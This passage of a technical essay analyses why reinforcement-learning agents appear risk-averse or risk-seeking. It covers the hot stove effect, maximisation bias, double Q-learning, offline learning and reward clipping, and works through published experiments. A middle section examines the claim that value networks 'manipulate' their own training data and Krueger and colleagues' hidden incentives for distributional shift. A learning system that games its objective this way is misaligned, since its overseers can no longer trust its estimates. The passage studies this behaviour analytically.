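In another simulation, the risky payoffs followed an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and the safe action paid 10. The agents again chose the safe action most of the time. The paper gives the exponential distribution a rate of 10, which would make its mean 0.1 and the safe action simply better. The test is informative only if 10 was in fact the mean. If so, it agrees with the long-run argument above, under which skewed payoffs should lead to the same preference. (Elsewhere the paper states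 that risk aversion is no longer perfect without symmetry, which neither this simulation nor the argument supports.)

A third simulation compared a sure payoff of 0.5 with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 2. Haupt and Narayanan say it falls outside the theorem's conditions because the payoffs are not centred on zero. But subtracting 0.5 from every reward gives a case the theorem covers, so the simulation adds little.

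In the most informative case, none of the best actions was fully safe. Three actions had a mean reward of zero, with rewards drawn uniformly from [−0.25, 0.25], [−0.5, 0.5] and [−1, 1], and a fourth always gave −1. Of these three, the agents chose the least variable most often and the most variable least often, with clear gaps between them. They were still risk-averse, but no longer perfectly so, because the estimate of the least variable action can now also fall after bad luck, and the agent then switches to a riskier one for a while.

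### When the risky option is better

When actions have equal mean rewards, risk aversion does not reduce the agent's expected reward, but Haupt and Narayanan's examples suggest that it can still be a problem for the people affected by the agent's decisions. A lender that learns from repayments may deny loans to applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even though these applicants repay as well on average as others.

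The same mechanism also delays learning when the risky option is better. In another of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the risky action had the higher mean reward, but after 1,000 steps the agents were still more likely than not to choose the safe one.

A worked example shows why this takes so long. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0 and the risky action gives a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1. For about 80% of agents, the running total of rewards falls below zero at least once, usually early on, and the agent then depends on random picks to recover. With an exploration rate of 1/t and two actions, the expected number of random picks of the risky action grows by only about 1.15 each time the run becomes ten times longer. If the total has fallen to −0.4, the agent needs at least four more risky rewards on average to bring it back above zero, because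 their mean is only 0.1.

The delay can be much longer if the risky option is better only because of rare large payoffs. In the running example (a sure 5 against a one-in-ten chance of 100), nine out of ten agents draw a 0 on their first try of the risky option. After that, they try it only when exploring at random, and they need ten more tries on average to get the 100. With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent makes one such try every 20 steps on average, so the first win takes about 200 steps. Meanwhile, the agent loses about 4.5 in expected reward per step, or about 900 in total. With an exploration rate of 1/t, the expected number of tries reaches ten only after about 270 million steps.

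The theorem's guarantee that the agent eventually settles on the option with the highest mean is therefore of little practical use with such a schedule, because the loss, though temporary in theory, can last longer than any real training run. Much of the loss comes from the exploration schedule, however, so the simulated delay at 1/t should not be taken as typical of agents that explore more.

### The broken-armed bandit

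The agents discussed so far average all their rewards. Q-learning agents usually have a constant learning rate instead, so their estimates never stop fluctuating. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) argues that these fluctuations can trap an agent in a "boring area", a part of the environment where rewards have a low mean and a low variance.

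The hot stove effect can trap an agent that has already learned to prefer the better, more variable option. A run of bad rewards can make the agent underestimate that option and switch to the less variable one. It can then switch back only after bad rewards make it underestimate the less variable option too, which seldom happens if that option's rewards hardly vary. Vivanti and colleagues call this the "boring areas trap" and claim that the agent cannot escape if those rewards do not vary at all.

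They tested the idea on what they call a broken-armed bandit. The left arm always pays 0, and the right arm's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The learning rate is 0.05, the discount factor is 0.95, and the exploration rate decays over time. All 100 agents started with estimates that made them prefer the right arm, but all of them ended up on the worse left arm. Unlike the delays above, this loss would be permanent.

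The result does not follow from the update rule that the paper prints, which is

new Q(a) = (1 − α) Q(a) + α (r + γ × the highest Q)

Here Q(a) is the estimate for arm a, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The rule bootstraps, meaning that its last term uses the agent's own estimate of future rewards to update its estimates. While the agent pulls the right arm, that arm's estimate settles around 20, since 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, and fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The left arm's estimate starts at 0, which is 11 standard deviations lower.

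Exploration narrows this gap. The agent loses only one reward by pulling the left arm if it then returns to the right arm, so exploratory pulls raise the left arm's estimate towards 0.95 × 20 = 19. The right arm's estimate will often drop below that, and the agent will then switch to the left arm. The left arm's estimate is now updated from its own value. Each pull adds no reward and multiplies the estimate by 0.9975, so at 19 it falls by about 0.05 per pull. If the right arm's estimate is 1 lower, the agent returns to it after about 20 pulls, even though the left arm's rewards do not vary. The agent would stay on the left arm permanently only if the right arm's estimate fell below zero, which practically never happens with these numbers.

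The result makes sense without bootstrapping. The right arm's estimate then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so zero is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the estimate drops below zero within about a thousand pulls on average. The left arm's estimate stays at exactly 0, so the agent then switches to the left arm and, once exploration has faded, stays there. Perhaps the program treated each pull as a complete episode, with no future reward to add.

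The follow-up, *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021), does not settle the question because it prints the same rule and parameters and reports the same outcome. Both papers refer to published code, which should show what the agents did.

A second experiment is consistent with either version of the rule. The left arm's payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the right arm's had one of 7, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. One agent switched to the left arm at episode 40 and returned to the right arm at episode 320. With bootstrapping, the right arm's estimate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 5, so a drop below zero is quite possible.

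### How exploration and the learning rate create the loss

For the version without bootstrapping, we can calculate the long-run behaviour from average waiting times, as we did for the softmax agent. The average wait for the next pull of the right arm is 1/(1 − ε/2) steps if the arm's estimate is above zero, and 1/(ε/2) steps if it is below. With the payoffs and learning rate of the broken-armed bandit and a constant exploration rate, this gives the following shares.

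| Exploration rate ε | Share of pulls on the better arm | Share if the agent knew the means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 7% | 99.95% |

As exploration fades, the share of choices that go to the better option approaches zero, which agrees with what Vivanti and colleagues observed. This fault is more serious than the one in Theorem 1, because an agent that averages all its rewards permanently prefers the safe option only if the means are equal, whereas an agent with a constant learning rate and vanishing exploration can end up on the safe option even when it is worse.

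The constant learning rate also makes the agent more risk-averse when the means are equal. If the payoffs are normally distributed, the risky option is the greedy choice only ε/2 of the time. At ε = 0.1 this is 5%, compared with 19% for the agent that averages its rewards.

In his follow-up, Vivanti concludes that Q-learning cannot solve bandit problems in some cases. These calculations suggest, more narrowly, that it fails when the learning rate is too high for the noise and exploration disappears. At a learning rate of 0.01, the right arm's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.18, so zero is more than five standard deviations from the mean and the agent almost never switches. Vivanti and colleagues make the same point, but add that such low learning rates slow training.

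They also overestimate how many agents start in the trap when the initial estimates are random, putting it at about half. An agent that initially overrates the boring option will choose it, receive its low rewards and lower its estimate of that option. The agent stays trapped only if its initial estimate of the better option is below the boring option's true average reward.

### Does a value network favour predictable rewards?

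Vivanti and colleagues describe a second problem, which concerns agents that estimate values with a neural network. Two common types are deep Q-networks, in which the network replaces the table of estimates, and actor–critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Training minimises the value network's loss, usually the squared difference between its prediction and the observed target. Vivanti and colleagues argue that because this loss measures accuracy and not reward, the network can reduce it by giving false estimates that send the agent to places where rewards are easy to predict. They call this the "manipulative consultant" problem, comparing the network to an investment consultant who is paid for accurate forecasts and therefore recommends dull investments.

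The first premise is that even a perfectly trained network has a higher loss where rewards vary more. This is correct. Vivanti derives that the expected squared error of such a network equals the variance of the reward. (The derivation assumes that the next state is certain. If it is not, the variation in its value adds to the loss.)

The second premise is that the average loss therefore falls when the agent moves to a low-variance area. This is also correct. In the bandit experiment, for example, agents on the right arm had larger errors than agents on the left arm. But these agents used a two-entry table instead of a network, and Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge that the loss had no effect on the policy, so the experiment shows only that the losses differ.

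The argument fails at its third premise, that training exploits this difference. The average loss is the sum, over all situations, of how often the agent meets each one times the loss there. A change in the network's parameters can lower this sum by making predictions more accurate or by changing how often the agent meets each situation. Ordinary gradient training calculates only the first effect, because it adjusts the predictions to fit the data that have arrived as though those data did not depend on the network. If the estimates are already correct, the average adjustment is zero in both noisy and quiet areas.

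In the bandit without bootstrapping, an estimate just below zero for the right arm would send the agent to the left arm and remove nearly all of its loss. But when the agent pulls the right arm, the reward is 1 on average, and the update moves the estimate up towards 1. The left arm's greater predictability does nothing to lower that estimate.

Exploration helps because it supplies the rewards that correct the agent's estimates. Vivanti and colleagues also suggest that exploration solves the problem, but for a different reason. They argue that an agent that still visits the noisy area has to predict it correctly, so the best policy has the lowest loss. In their own bandit, however, the inferior policy still has a far lower loss when the agent explores. With ε at 0.1 and correct estimates, the agent pulls the right arm 95% of the time with an average squared error of 6.25, for an overall loss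 of about 5.9. If its estimate for the right arm were just below zero, it would pull that arm only 5% of the time, with a squared error of about 7.25, and the loss would be about 0.4.

### What else could draw an agent to quiet areas

A closely related experiment shows when a learner does start to influence its own data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that could improve their results by changing the data they will receive. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next step. A worse prediction now therefore makes the next task easier, much as a false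 value estimate would in the consultant story.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With this addition, many learners did make the worse prediction, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The selection step compares only final results, so it favours learners with easy data, however the data became easy.

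The manipulative consultant problem could therefore occur if someone selects value networks by their loss. For example, a developer who trains several agents and keeps the one whose critic has the lowest error may well pick one that has settled in an area where rewards have little noise. Selecting by reward avoids this particular bias.

Krueger and colleagues also found an effect without any selection, in a game where an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero ignores future rewards, so it should always defect. Yet in three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and to defect after defecting, when they are lower. This brings its value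 estimates for the two actions close together. The agents behaved as though they valued the future because of this correlation in their data. The experiment did not involve risk, but it shows that we cannot infer from an agent's behaviour that it was trained to follow the corresponding incentive.

The mechanism behind Theorem 1 is a more likely cause of an attraction to low-variance areas than manipulation is. With a constant learning rate, noisy rewards shift a network's estimates by large amounts, so the ranking of actions soon changes and the agent moves elsewhere. In a low-variance area the shifts are small and the agent stays longer. It would then spend much of its time in such areas even though no update is meant to lower the loss. Vivanti and colleagues want to explain why the loss of a value network sometimes keeps falling while the agent's score gets worse. On this account, the loss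 falls because the agent has moved to a low-variance area.

Their test with a neural network does not distinguish these explanations. They trained a deep Q-network to steer a simulated car and, after the first 1,000 games, added noise to the rewards where they varied least. The car then drove for longer than without the added noise, while adding the same noise everywhere made it perform worse. But adding noise where rewards vary little changes both the loss there and how easily the agent leaves, so the improvement is consistent with either explanation.

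## How noise can make an agent prefer high-variance actions

The mechanisms described so far make an agent underrate variable options, but noise can also make it overrate them. An agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance. This effect, called maximisation bias, makes the highest estimate too high on average, even if each individual estimate is right on average.

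Suppose two options are both worth 0 and the agent's estimates of them have independent standard normal errors. The larger estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The expected average is 0 and the expected distance is 2/√π, about 1.13, so the larger estimate averages about 0.56. With ten options, the largest estimate averages about 1.54. The errors shrink with the square root of the number of rewards behind each estimate, as the table shows for rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

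| Options, all worth 0 | Highest estimate after 1 reward each | After 25 each | After 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

*Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum is never below the maximum of the expected values. This holds whatever the source of the errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that noisy rewards, a network's imperfect fit and a changing environment can all bias the maximum upwards.

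Whether this makes the agent prefer high-variance options depends on how many noisy options there are. If a safe option and a noisy one have the same mean and symmetric payoffs, and the agent has sampled them equally often, the noisy one looks better half the time. With ten such noisy options, at least one looks better than the safe option 99.9% of the time.

### How Q-learning passes the error back

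In a bandit, the bias affects only the current choice. In a problem with several states, Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state to update the value of the action that led there, so an overestimate spreads to earlier states.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much one update adds. If n actions have the same true value and the errors are uniform between −ε and ε (here a size of error, not an exploration rate), the expected overestimate is

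γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

where γ is the discount factor. With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, each update adds about 0.06. If the same thing happens in every state, the additions accumulate to about 1.3. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth 1, with a penalty of 1 for collisions. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more. Even the method that worked best failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

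An equal overestimate for every action would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, stress that only uneven overestimation misleads the agent. In an example where one step leads to a choice between k equally good actions with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the overestimate is at least

0.68 × γσ√(ln k) / √N

after N tries of each action, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. (The bound is exact for two actions and about a third too low for ten.) The step that leads to noisier rewards, or to more actions, gets the larger bonus.

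Sutton and Barto's textbook example shows the resulting mistake. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to a state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a normally distributed reward (mean −0.1, standard deviation 1). The agent should go right. But if there are ten actions on the left and the agent has tried each once, the highest of its ten estimates averages 1.44. If it samples the actions evenly, it must try each about 240 times before this average falls below zero.

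In Sutton and Barto's simulations, Q-learning agents with an exploration rate of 0.1 soon went left much more often than right. The preference then faded, because an agent that goes left retries the action with the highest estimate and learns that it is worth less than estimated. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the agents still went left about 10% of the time, while random exploration accounts for only 5%. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) finds the same early preference in a variant with several states on the left.

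### Roulette and the limits of experience

Retrying an overvalued action does not always correct the agent's estimate quickly. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) applied Q-learning to roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away for a reward of zero. The discount factor was 0.95, and every trial updated all the actions. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, the agent valued every bet at more than $22. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, still far above the value of walking away.

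These overestimates survived because most of each update came from the agent's own estimates. Suppose all bets have the same inflated value. The target for a bet is then its real payoff plus 95% of that value, so even a full update would remove only 5% of the error. With a learning rate of 1/n, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.05), so the number of updates must grow about a millionfold to halve it. In a bandit without future rewards, the target is the reward itself, so a full update would replace the old estimate entirely.

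### Double Q-learning and the clipped estimate

The bias arises because the agent uses the same estimates to choose the best action and to value it. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced as a remedy, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates one of them at random at each step. To update A, the agent selects the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but uses that action's value from B. Luck that inflates an action's value in A should not also inflate it in B, because B is updated from different experiences.

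This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. On average, B's estimate equals the true value of the action that A picked. If A sometimes picks a worse action, that average is below the value of the best one. If all actions are equally good, the estimate is unbiased.

TD3, a common algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, is more pessimistic. It trains two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates, a step called clipping. In a version for discrete actions, A picks the action and the agent uses the lower of A's and B's values for it. The result can never exceed B's value, so on average it is no higher than the double estimate.

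The running example, a choice between a sure 5 and a one-in-ten chance of 100, shows how large these biases are. Suppose each set of estimates comes from ten tries of each option.

| Method | Average estimate of the best option's value |
|---|---|
| True value | 10 |
| Highest estimate in one set | 11.7 |
| Double estimate | 8.3 |
| Clipped double estimate | 6.7 |

Now suppose that an earlier state lets each of the three agents, which all have the same risk-neutral objective, take a sure payoff instead of entering this bandit. If the sure payoff is 11, the average single estimate of the bandit's value is higher, so choosing by it would look risk-seeking. If the sure payoff is 9, the average double and clipped estimates are lower, so choosing by either would look cautious.

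Clipping also penalises uncertainty when there is only one action to value. If two estimates of its value have independent normal errors of the same size, the lower one is on average 0.56 standard errors too low. Noisy payoffs make the standard error larger, so the penalty falls mostly on variable options. In practice the penalty is smaller because the two networks learn from similar data. It is about 0.18 standard errors if their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

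### Over- and underestimation in deep networks

Deep Q-networks have no second table, so Double DQN, the usual adaptation, takes the second estimate from an older copy of the same network. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that this copy is too similar to the current network to remove the bias. They trained agents on 57 Atari games and compared the predicted values with the returns the agents achieved. Double DQN overestimated the returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

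Their own method trains two sets of estimates that share most of one network. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47. With two fully separate networks, the agents often underestimated instead. This version still beat Double DQN by 23% on their summary score, compared with 31% for the version with a shared network. Giving each separate network its own training data lowered the estimates further but made performance much worse, so less overestimation does not guarantee better play.

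Results from simulated robots support pessimism more strongly. In these tests, Döring and colleagues found that clipping outperformed both single and double estimates by a wide margin. It also outperformed their own method, which relies more on the double estimate where returns vary more. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports much worse performance without a similar safeguard, which discards the largest values from the training target.

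But pessimistic estimates can be too low. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) describes how TD3's low estimates spread to earlier states just as high ones do, and proposes mixing estimates, with one setting to adjust the balance between the two extremes. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) also makes the direction of the bias adjustable, by taking the minimum over a variable number of estimates, because replacing overestimation with underestimation does not help in every task.

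These studies show that deep agents misestimate values and that corrections can reverse the sign of the error, but none of them measured a risk premium. It is less clear how often these errors make an agent prefer or avoid variable options, since overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

### Learning from data the agent cannot add to

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, so it cannot try a promising action to check whether the log was misleading.

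Suppose a log contains ten tries of each of twenty risky options, all of which pay 100 with probability 0.03 and otherwise 0. Each is worth 3 on average, less than a sure 5. But a single win in ten tries gives an average of 10, and there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the twenty options has a win. An agent that follows the averages in the log will almost always choose a risky option, and it gets no new data to correct the mistake. An agent that can collect new rewards will try the option again. If the option has won once in ten tries, eleven more zeros bring its average below 5, and the agent stops choosing it. Eventually the agent abandons all twenty and takes the sure 5.

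The log may also have the opposite bias. If it comes from an agent that stopped choosing options after unlucky rewards, it contains the underestimates caused by the hot stove effect, and an offline learner trained on it will learn them.

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) addresses policies that imitate the whole range of actions in such logs, including unreliable ones that succeeded by chance. The problem gets worse with n-step targets, which add up the next n logged rewards and use an estimate for the rest, because longer sums vary more, though they rely less on the agent's own estimates.

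Their method, VAN-Flow, has three parts. A value network predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns. A second network generates several candidate actions that resemble those in the data. The agent then picks the candidate with the highest "variance-averse expectation", an average in which a return z has the weight

p(z) × (1 − C(z))^δ

before rescaling so that the weights sum to one. Here p(z) is the predicted probability of z, C(z) is the probability of a return no higher than z, and δ sets the strength of the aversion. High returns lose the most weight. The theorem in the paper covers a closely related exact form, which at equal means never prefers the more dispersed of two options that it can rank by dispersion.

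Kang and Kwon present this as a way to find reliable actions, but by the definition used in earlier sections it is an explicit risk-sensitive objective. In its exact form, the risky option of the running example is worth 100 × 0.1^(δ+1), which falls below the safe option's 5 once δ exceeds about 0.3. At δ = 2, which they use for nearly all tasks, the risky option is worth 0.1. An agent following the rule would therefore reject an option with twice the mean payoff even if its estimated probabilities were exactly right.

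Kang and Kwon compared how often a simulated four-legged robot found its way through a large maze after training on either a low-variance or a high-variance dataset.

| Method, all with n-step targets | Low-variance data | High-variance data |
|---|---|---|
| FQL-n, which can imitate many kinds of action | 91% | 1% |
| ReBRAC-n, with a simpler policy | 82% | 33% |
| VAN-Flow | 95% | 84% |

FQL-n collapsed, as we would expect if lucky outcomes misled the agent. But the variance-averse rule explains only a small part of VAN-Flow's advantage. When Kang and Kwon replaced this rule with the ordinary mean and changed nothing else, success on one task with the high-variance data fell from 93% to 84%. In two other mazes, success fell from 87% to 77% and from 71% to 38%. Conditional value at risk, which also penalises bad outcomes, reached only 2% success on the high-variance task, so not every form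 of caution helps.

The experiments did not measure overestimation, so they do not establish that the failing agents overrated lucky actions. It is also unclear what the rule penalises, because an n-step return depends on what the logged policy did after the action. An action can therefore look unreliable because some of the people or programs that produced the log made poor choices afterwards.

### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy television

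Maximisation bias depends on mistaken estimates. A bonus for curiosity can attract an agent to noise even when its estimates are correct.

Developers sometimes add such a bonus when rewards are so rare that the agent has little to learn from. In a common form, the agent tries to predict what it will observe next and receives extra reward proportional to its squared prediction error. This draws the agent to unfamiliar places. As it learns to predict them, the bonus fades and it moves on.

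Even the best possible prediction of pure noise has an expected squared error equal to the noise's variance, as with the value networks in the previous section, so the bonus never fades. The standard example is a maze with a television that shows random images. The agent may stop in front of it and stay there, because it keeps receiving a bonus for images it can't predict.

If the agent has to predict its payoffs, an option's total reward averages its mean payoff plus b times its variance, where b is the weight of the bonus. This is the mean-minus-variance criterion with the sign of the variance term reversed. The options worth 3 in the example above have a variance of 291, so the agent prefers them to a sure 5 when b exceeds about 0.007, however much data it has.

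Often the agent has to predict images or other observations instead. It may then favour a noisy screen even if the screen's payoffs are steady. An observer could mistake this for a taste for risk if the noisy observations accompany variable payoffs. Bonuses that depend only on how rarely the agent has tried an action don't have this problem, since they shrink with every try.

### When caution wins and when variance seeking wins

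Without a curiosity bonus, the agent's apparent risk attitude depends on whether it can test its high estimates. If it can, it corrects the overestimates while the underestimates last, as in the hot stove effect, and it appears cautious. If it can't, because the data are fixed or training has only begun, the highest estimate is likely to belong to a noisy option whose sampled rewards happened to be high.

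In Sutton and Barto's example, the agent prefers the noisy branch at first and the preference later declines, which fits this rule. Van Hasselt notes that ε-greedy agents choose overestimated actions more often, which can reduce the overestimation. The bandit results in earlier sections support the other half of the rule, since those agents could test every high estimate and ended up favouring the safe option.

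The roulette example shows that trying an action often is not enough to correct an overestimate of its value. The real rewards must also outweigh the agent's own estimates of the future, and with a discount factor close to 1 this can take longer than any training run. Döring and colleagues observed a similar delay in a small grid world with a region of low but highly variable rewards. Q-learning agents overestimated the actions that led to this region and spent much of their time there, even though they could act and learn from the results. The agents that overestimated values in nearly all Atari games also kept collecting new data. If the reward source itself has a fixed error, trying actions more often cannot correct it. This matters when the reward comes from a learned model.

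For offline data, the support is mostly theoretical. The arithmetic in the twenty-option example is correct, but the result depends on having many noisy options. With only one risky option worth 10 and ten logged tries, an agent that follows the averages takes the sure 5 in 35% of cases because the log contains no win. Kang and Kwon's results are consistent with variance seeking, but their experiments compared datasets and methods and did not vary the agent's ability to test its estimates. A direct test would be to give two agents the same payoffs and initial log, let only one collect more data, and compare their risk premiums.

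## Loss functions, clipping and rescaling that replace the mean

The biases in earlier sections come from how an agent gathers and selects its data. If the agent had to try every option a million times and average the rewards, its estimates would be right and its risk attitude would disappear. The attitude is transient in this sense, although an agent that chooses its own actions may keep it for longer than any training run. A learning rule's fixed point is the value at which it settles when given unlimited data. For several common rules this value is not the mean, and the resulting fixed-point risk attitude persists however much data the agent gathers.

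### Where an estimate settles

Training adjusts an estimate to reduce its average loss. Each payoff pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength that depends on the loss function, and the estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance.

With squared error, each payoff moves the agent's estimate toward it by an amount proportional to the error. In the running example, the risky option pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the agent's estimate for that option is m, one payoff in ten moves it up in proportion to 100 − m, and nine in ten move it down in proportion to m. These balance when m is 10, the mean. With absolute error, every payoff moves the estimate by the same amount, regardless of the size of the error. The nine downward moves outweigh the one upward move, so the estimate settles at 0, the median.

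A quantile loss weights underestimates and overestimates differently by a fixed factor, which moves the estimate from the median to another quantile. For the risky option, which pays 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the estimate is 0 for every quantile below the 90th percentile and 100 for every quantile above it. An agent can recover the mean by learning many quantiles and averaging them. With 200 evenly spaced quantiles, 20 lie above the 90th percentile and the average is 10. But if the option paid 10,000 with probability 0.001, the mean would still be 10, while all 200 quantiles and their average would be 0.

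The Huber loss is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones, so its pull on the estimate grows with the error up to a threshold and then stays constant. For a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 1 limits the upward pull of the 100 payoff to 1, and the estimate m settles where 0.9 × m = 0.1 × 1, at about 0.11. A threshold of T gives an estimate of T/9 (for T up to 90), so the agent prefers a sure 5 to the gamble unless T is above 45.

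The Huber loss does not always make an agent cautious, because it reduces the influence of rare losses as much as that of rare wins. An option that pays 6 with probability 0.95 and −14 otherwise has a mean of 5. With a threshold of 1, the agent values it at 5.95 and prefers it to a sure 5.5. If the rare loss grows from 14 to 1,000, the mean falls to about −44, but the agent's estimate stays at 5.95.

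### Clipping in deep Q-networks

Reward clipping began as a way to train one program on many games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven Atari games with the same settings. Because scores differ widely between games, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the errors and made it easier to use the same learning rate for every game. They warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

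In the running example, clipping reduces the safe reward to 1 and the risky option's mean to 0.1. The agent would prefer the safe option however large the risky reward was. It would choose a sure 5 over a 99% chance of a million, because the clipped mean of the risky option would be 0.99, which is less than 1. The preference reverses for losses. A sure loss of 5 becomes −1 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 becomes −0.1 on average, so the agent chooses the risky option even though its average loss before clipping is twice as large.

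Clipping can change the best policy even when nothing is random. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of bowling, where a clipped agent gets the same reward for one pin as for all ten. The effect of clipping also depends on how a game divides its rewards. If the safe option gave its reward of 5 as five separate rewards of 1, clipping would not reduce the total. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) notes that clipped agents prefer many small rewards to a single large one. It suggests that this may partly explain why agents in Kangaroo collect rewards on the first level and never try to reach the next, though poor exploration would have the same result.

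The 2013 agent used squared error. The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, also clipped the error in each update to between −1 and 1 to make training more stable, which amounts to a Huber loss with a threshold of 1. The wording is easy to misread, and in a programming question titled *loss clipping in tensor flow on deepmind s dqn*, a developer quotes the passage and reports that the agent failed to learn the proper policy after they clipped the loss itself. A clipped loss is flat beyond its limit, so large errors produce no update. In the running example, a win would never change an estimate near 0, and a zero would never change an estimate near 100.

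In a single bandit choice, the Huber loss adds no bias if an option's clipped rewards are all 0 or 1, because the errors stay within 1, where the loss works like squared error. It can bias the estimate if the same option can bring both gains and losses. An option that gives 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise has a mean of 0.9, but its estimate settles at about 0.95. The Huber loss can also add bias in longer problems, where total future rewards vary by more than 1, or when a developer stops clipping rewards. An agent trained on the real payoffs with a Huber threshold of 1 values the safe option at 5 and the risky one at 0.11. Removing only the clipping or only the Huber loss therefore does not restore the mean.

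### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues wanted the stability of clipping without discarding the size of rewards. Their agent learns a compressed version of each value, based on the function sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1). To update an estimate, it converts its value for the next state back to ordinary units, adds the reward, and compresses the sum.

For the risky option, the function compresses a win of 100 to about 9.05. The average over wins and zeros is 0.905, which corresponds to only 2.6 in ordinary units, so the sure 5 looks better. (Pohlen and colleagues add a small linear term, 0.01x, to the function, which raises the estimate to 2.9.) The estimate is too low because the function is concave for gains, so it shrinks large wins more than small ones.

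Pohlen and colleagues prove that compression leaves the best policy unchanged if the function is linear or the environment is deterministic. For random environments, they prove that the estimates still converge if the discount factor is low enough, but note that the resulting policy may not be the best one. With their constants, the proof requires a discount factor below about 0.02, whereas they used 0.999. They leave further study of random environments to future work.

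The agent outscored an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. In a comparison on six games, it did significantly worse without the compression. These results are weak evidence about risk because the games contain little randomness.

The agent also kept the Huber loss and applied it to the compressed values. By itself, this would lower the estimate for the risky option from 2.9 to 0.23. But the agent also replayed experiences with larger errors more often, which raises the estimate. If it replayed each experience in proportion to the size of its error, the two effects would cancel exactly here and the estimate would return to 2.9. The fixed point therefore depends on how the agent samples stored experience as well as on the loss.

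Pohlen and colleagues mention that Atari agents also become risk-averse because most developers end a training episode when the agent loses a life. The agent then receives no further reward, so this choice changes the payoffs rather than how the agent averages them.

### Logarithms and the order of averaging

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, compressed values for a different purpose. With a low discount factor, the differences between good and bad actions become tiny in states far from a reward, and one network struggles to represent tiny and large differences at once. A logarithm makes them more similar in size. For non-negative values, the mapping is

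f(x) = c ln(x + γ^k) + d

where γ is the discount factor and c, d and k are settings.

Van Seijen and colleagues point out that averaging logarithms underestimates random payoffs. With the discount factor of 0.96 and k of 100 they used on Atari games, direct averaging would give the risky option a value of only about 0.02. They avoid most of this error by splitting each update into two steps. The agent first moves part of the way from its current value to the new target in ordinary units, then converts the result to a logarithm and moves its stored estimate towards that. If the first step size shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, the values converge to those of ordinary Q-learning.

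On Atari, however, van Seijen and colleagues fixed the first step size at 0.1. With that step size, an agent that stores its estimates in a table would value the risky option at about 6.0, more than the sure 5 but well below 10. A first step size of 0.01 would give 9.6.

DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences imagined with that model, uses a similar function called symlog:

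symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) wanted one set of settings to work for more than 150 tasks with very different reward scales. They rejected absolute and Huber losses because these slow learning when targets are large. With squared error on symlog values, the estimate for the risky option settles at 0.59.

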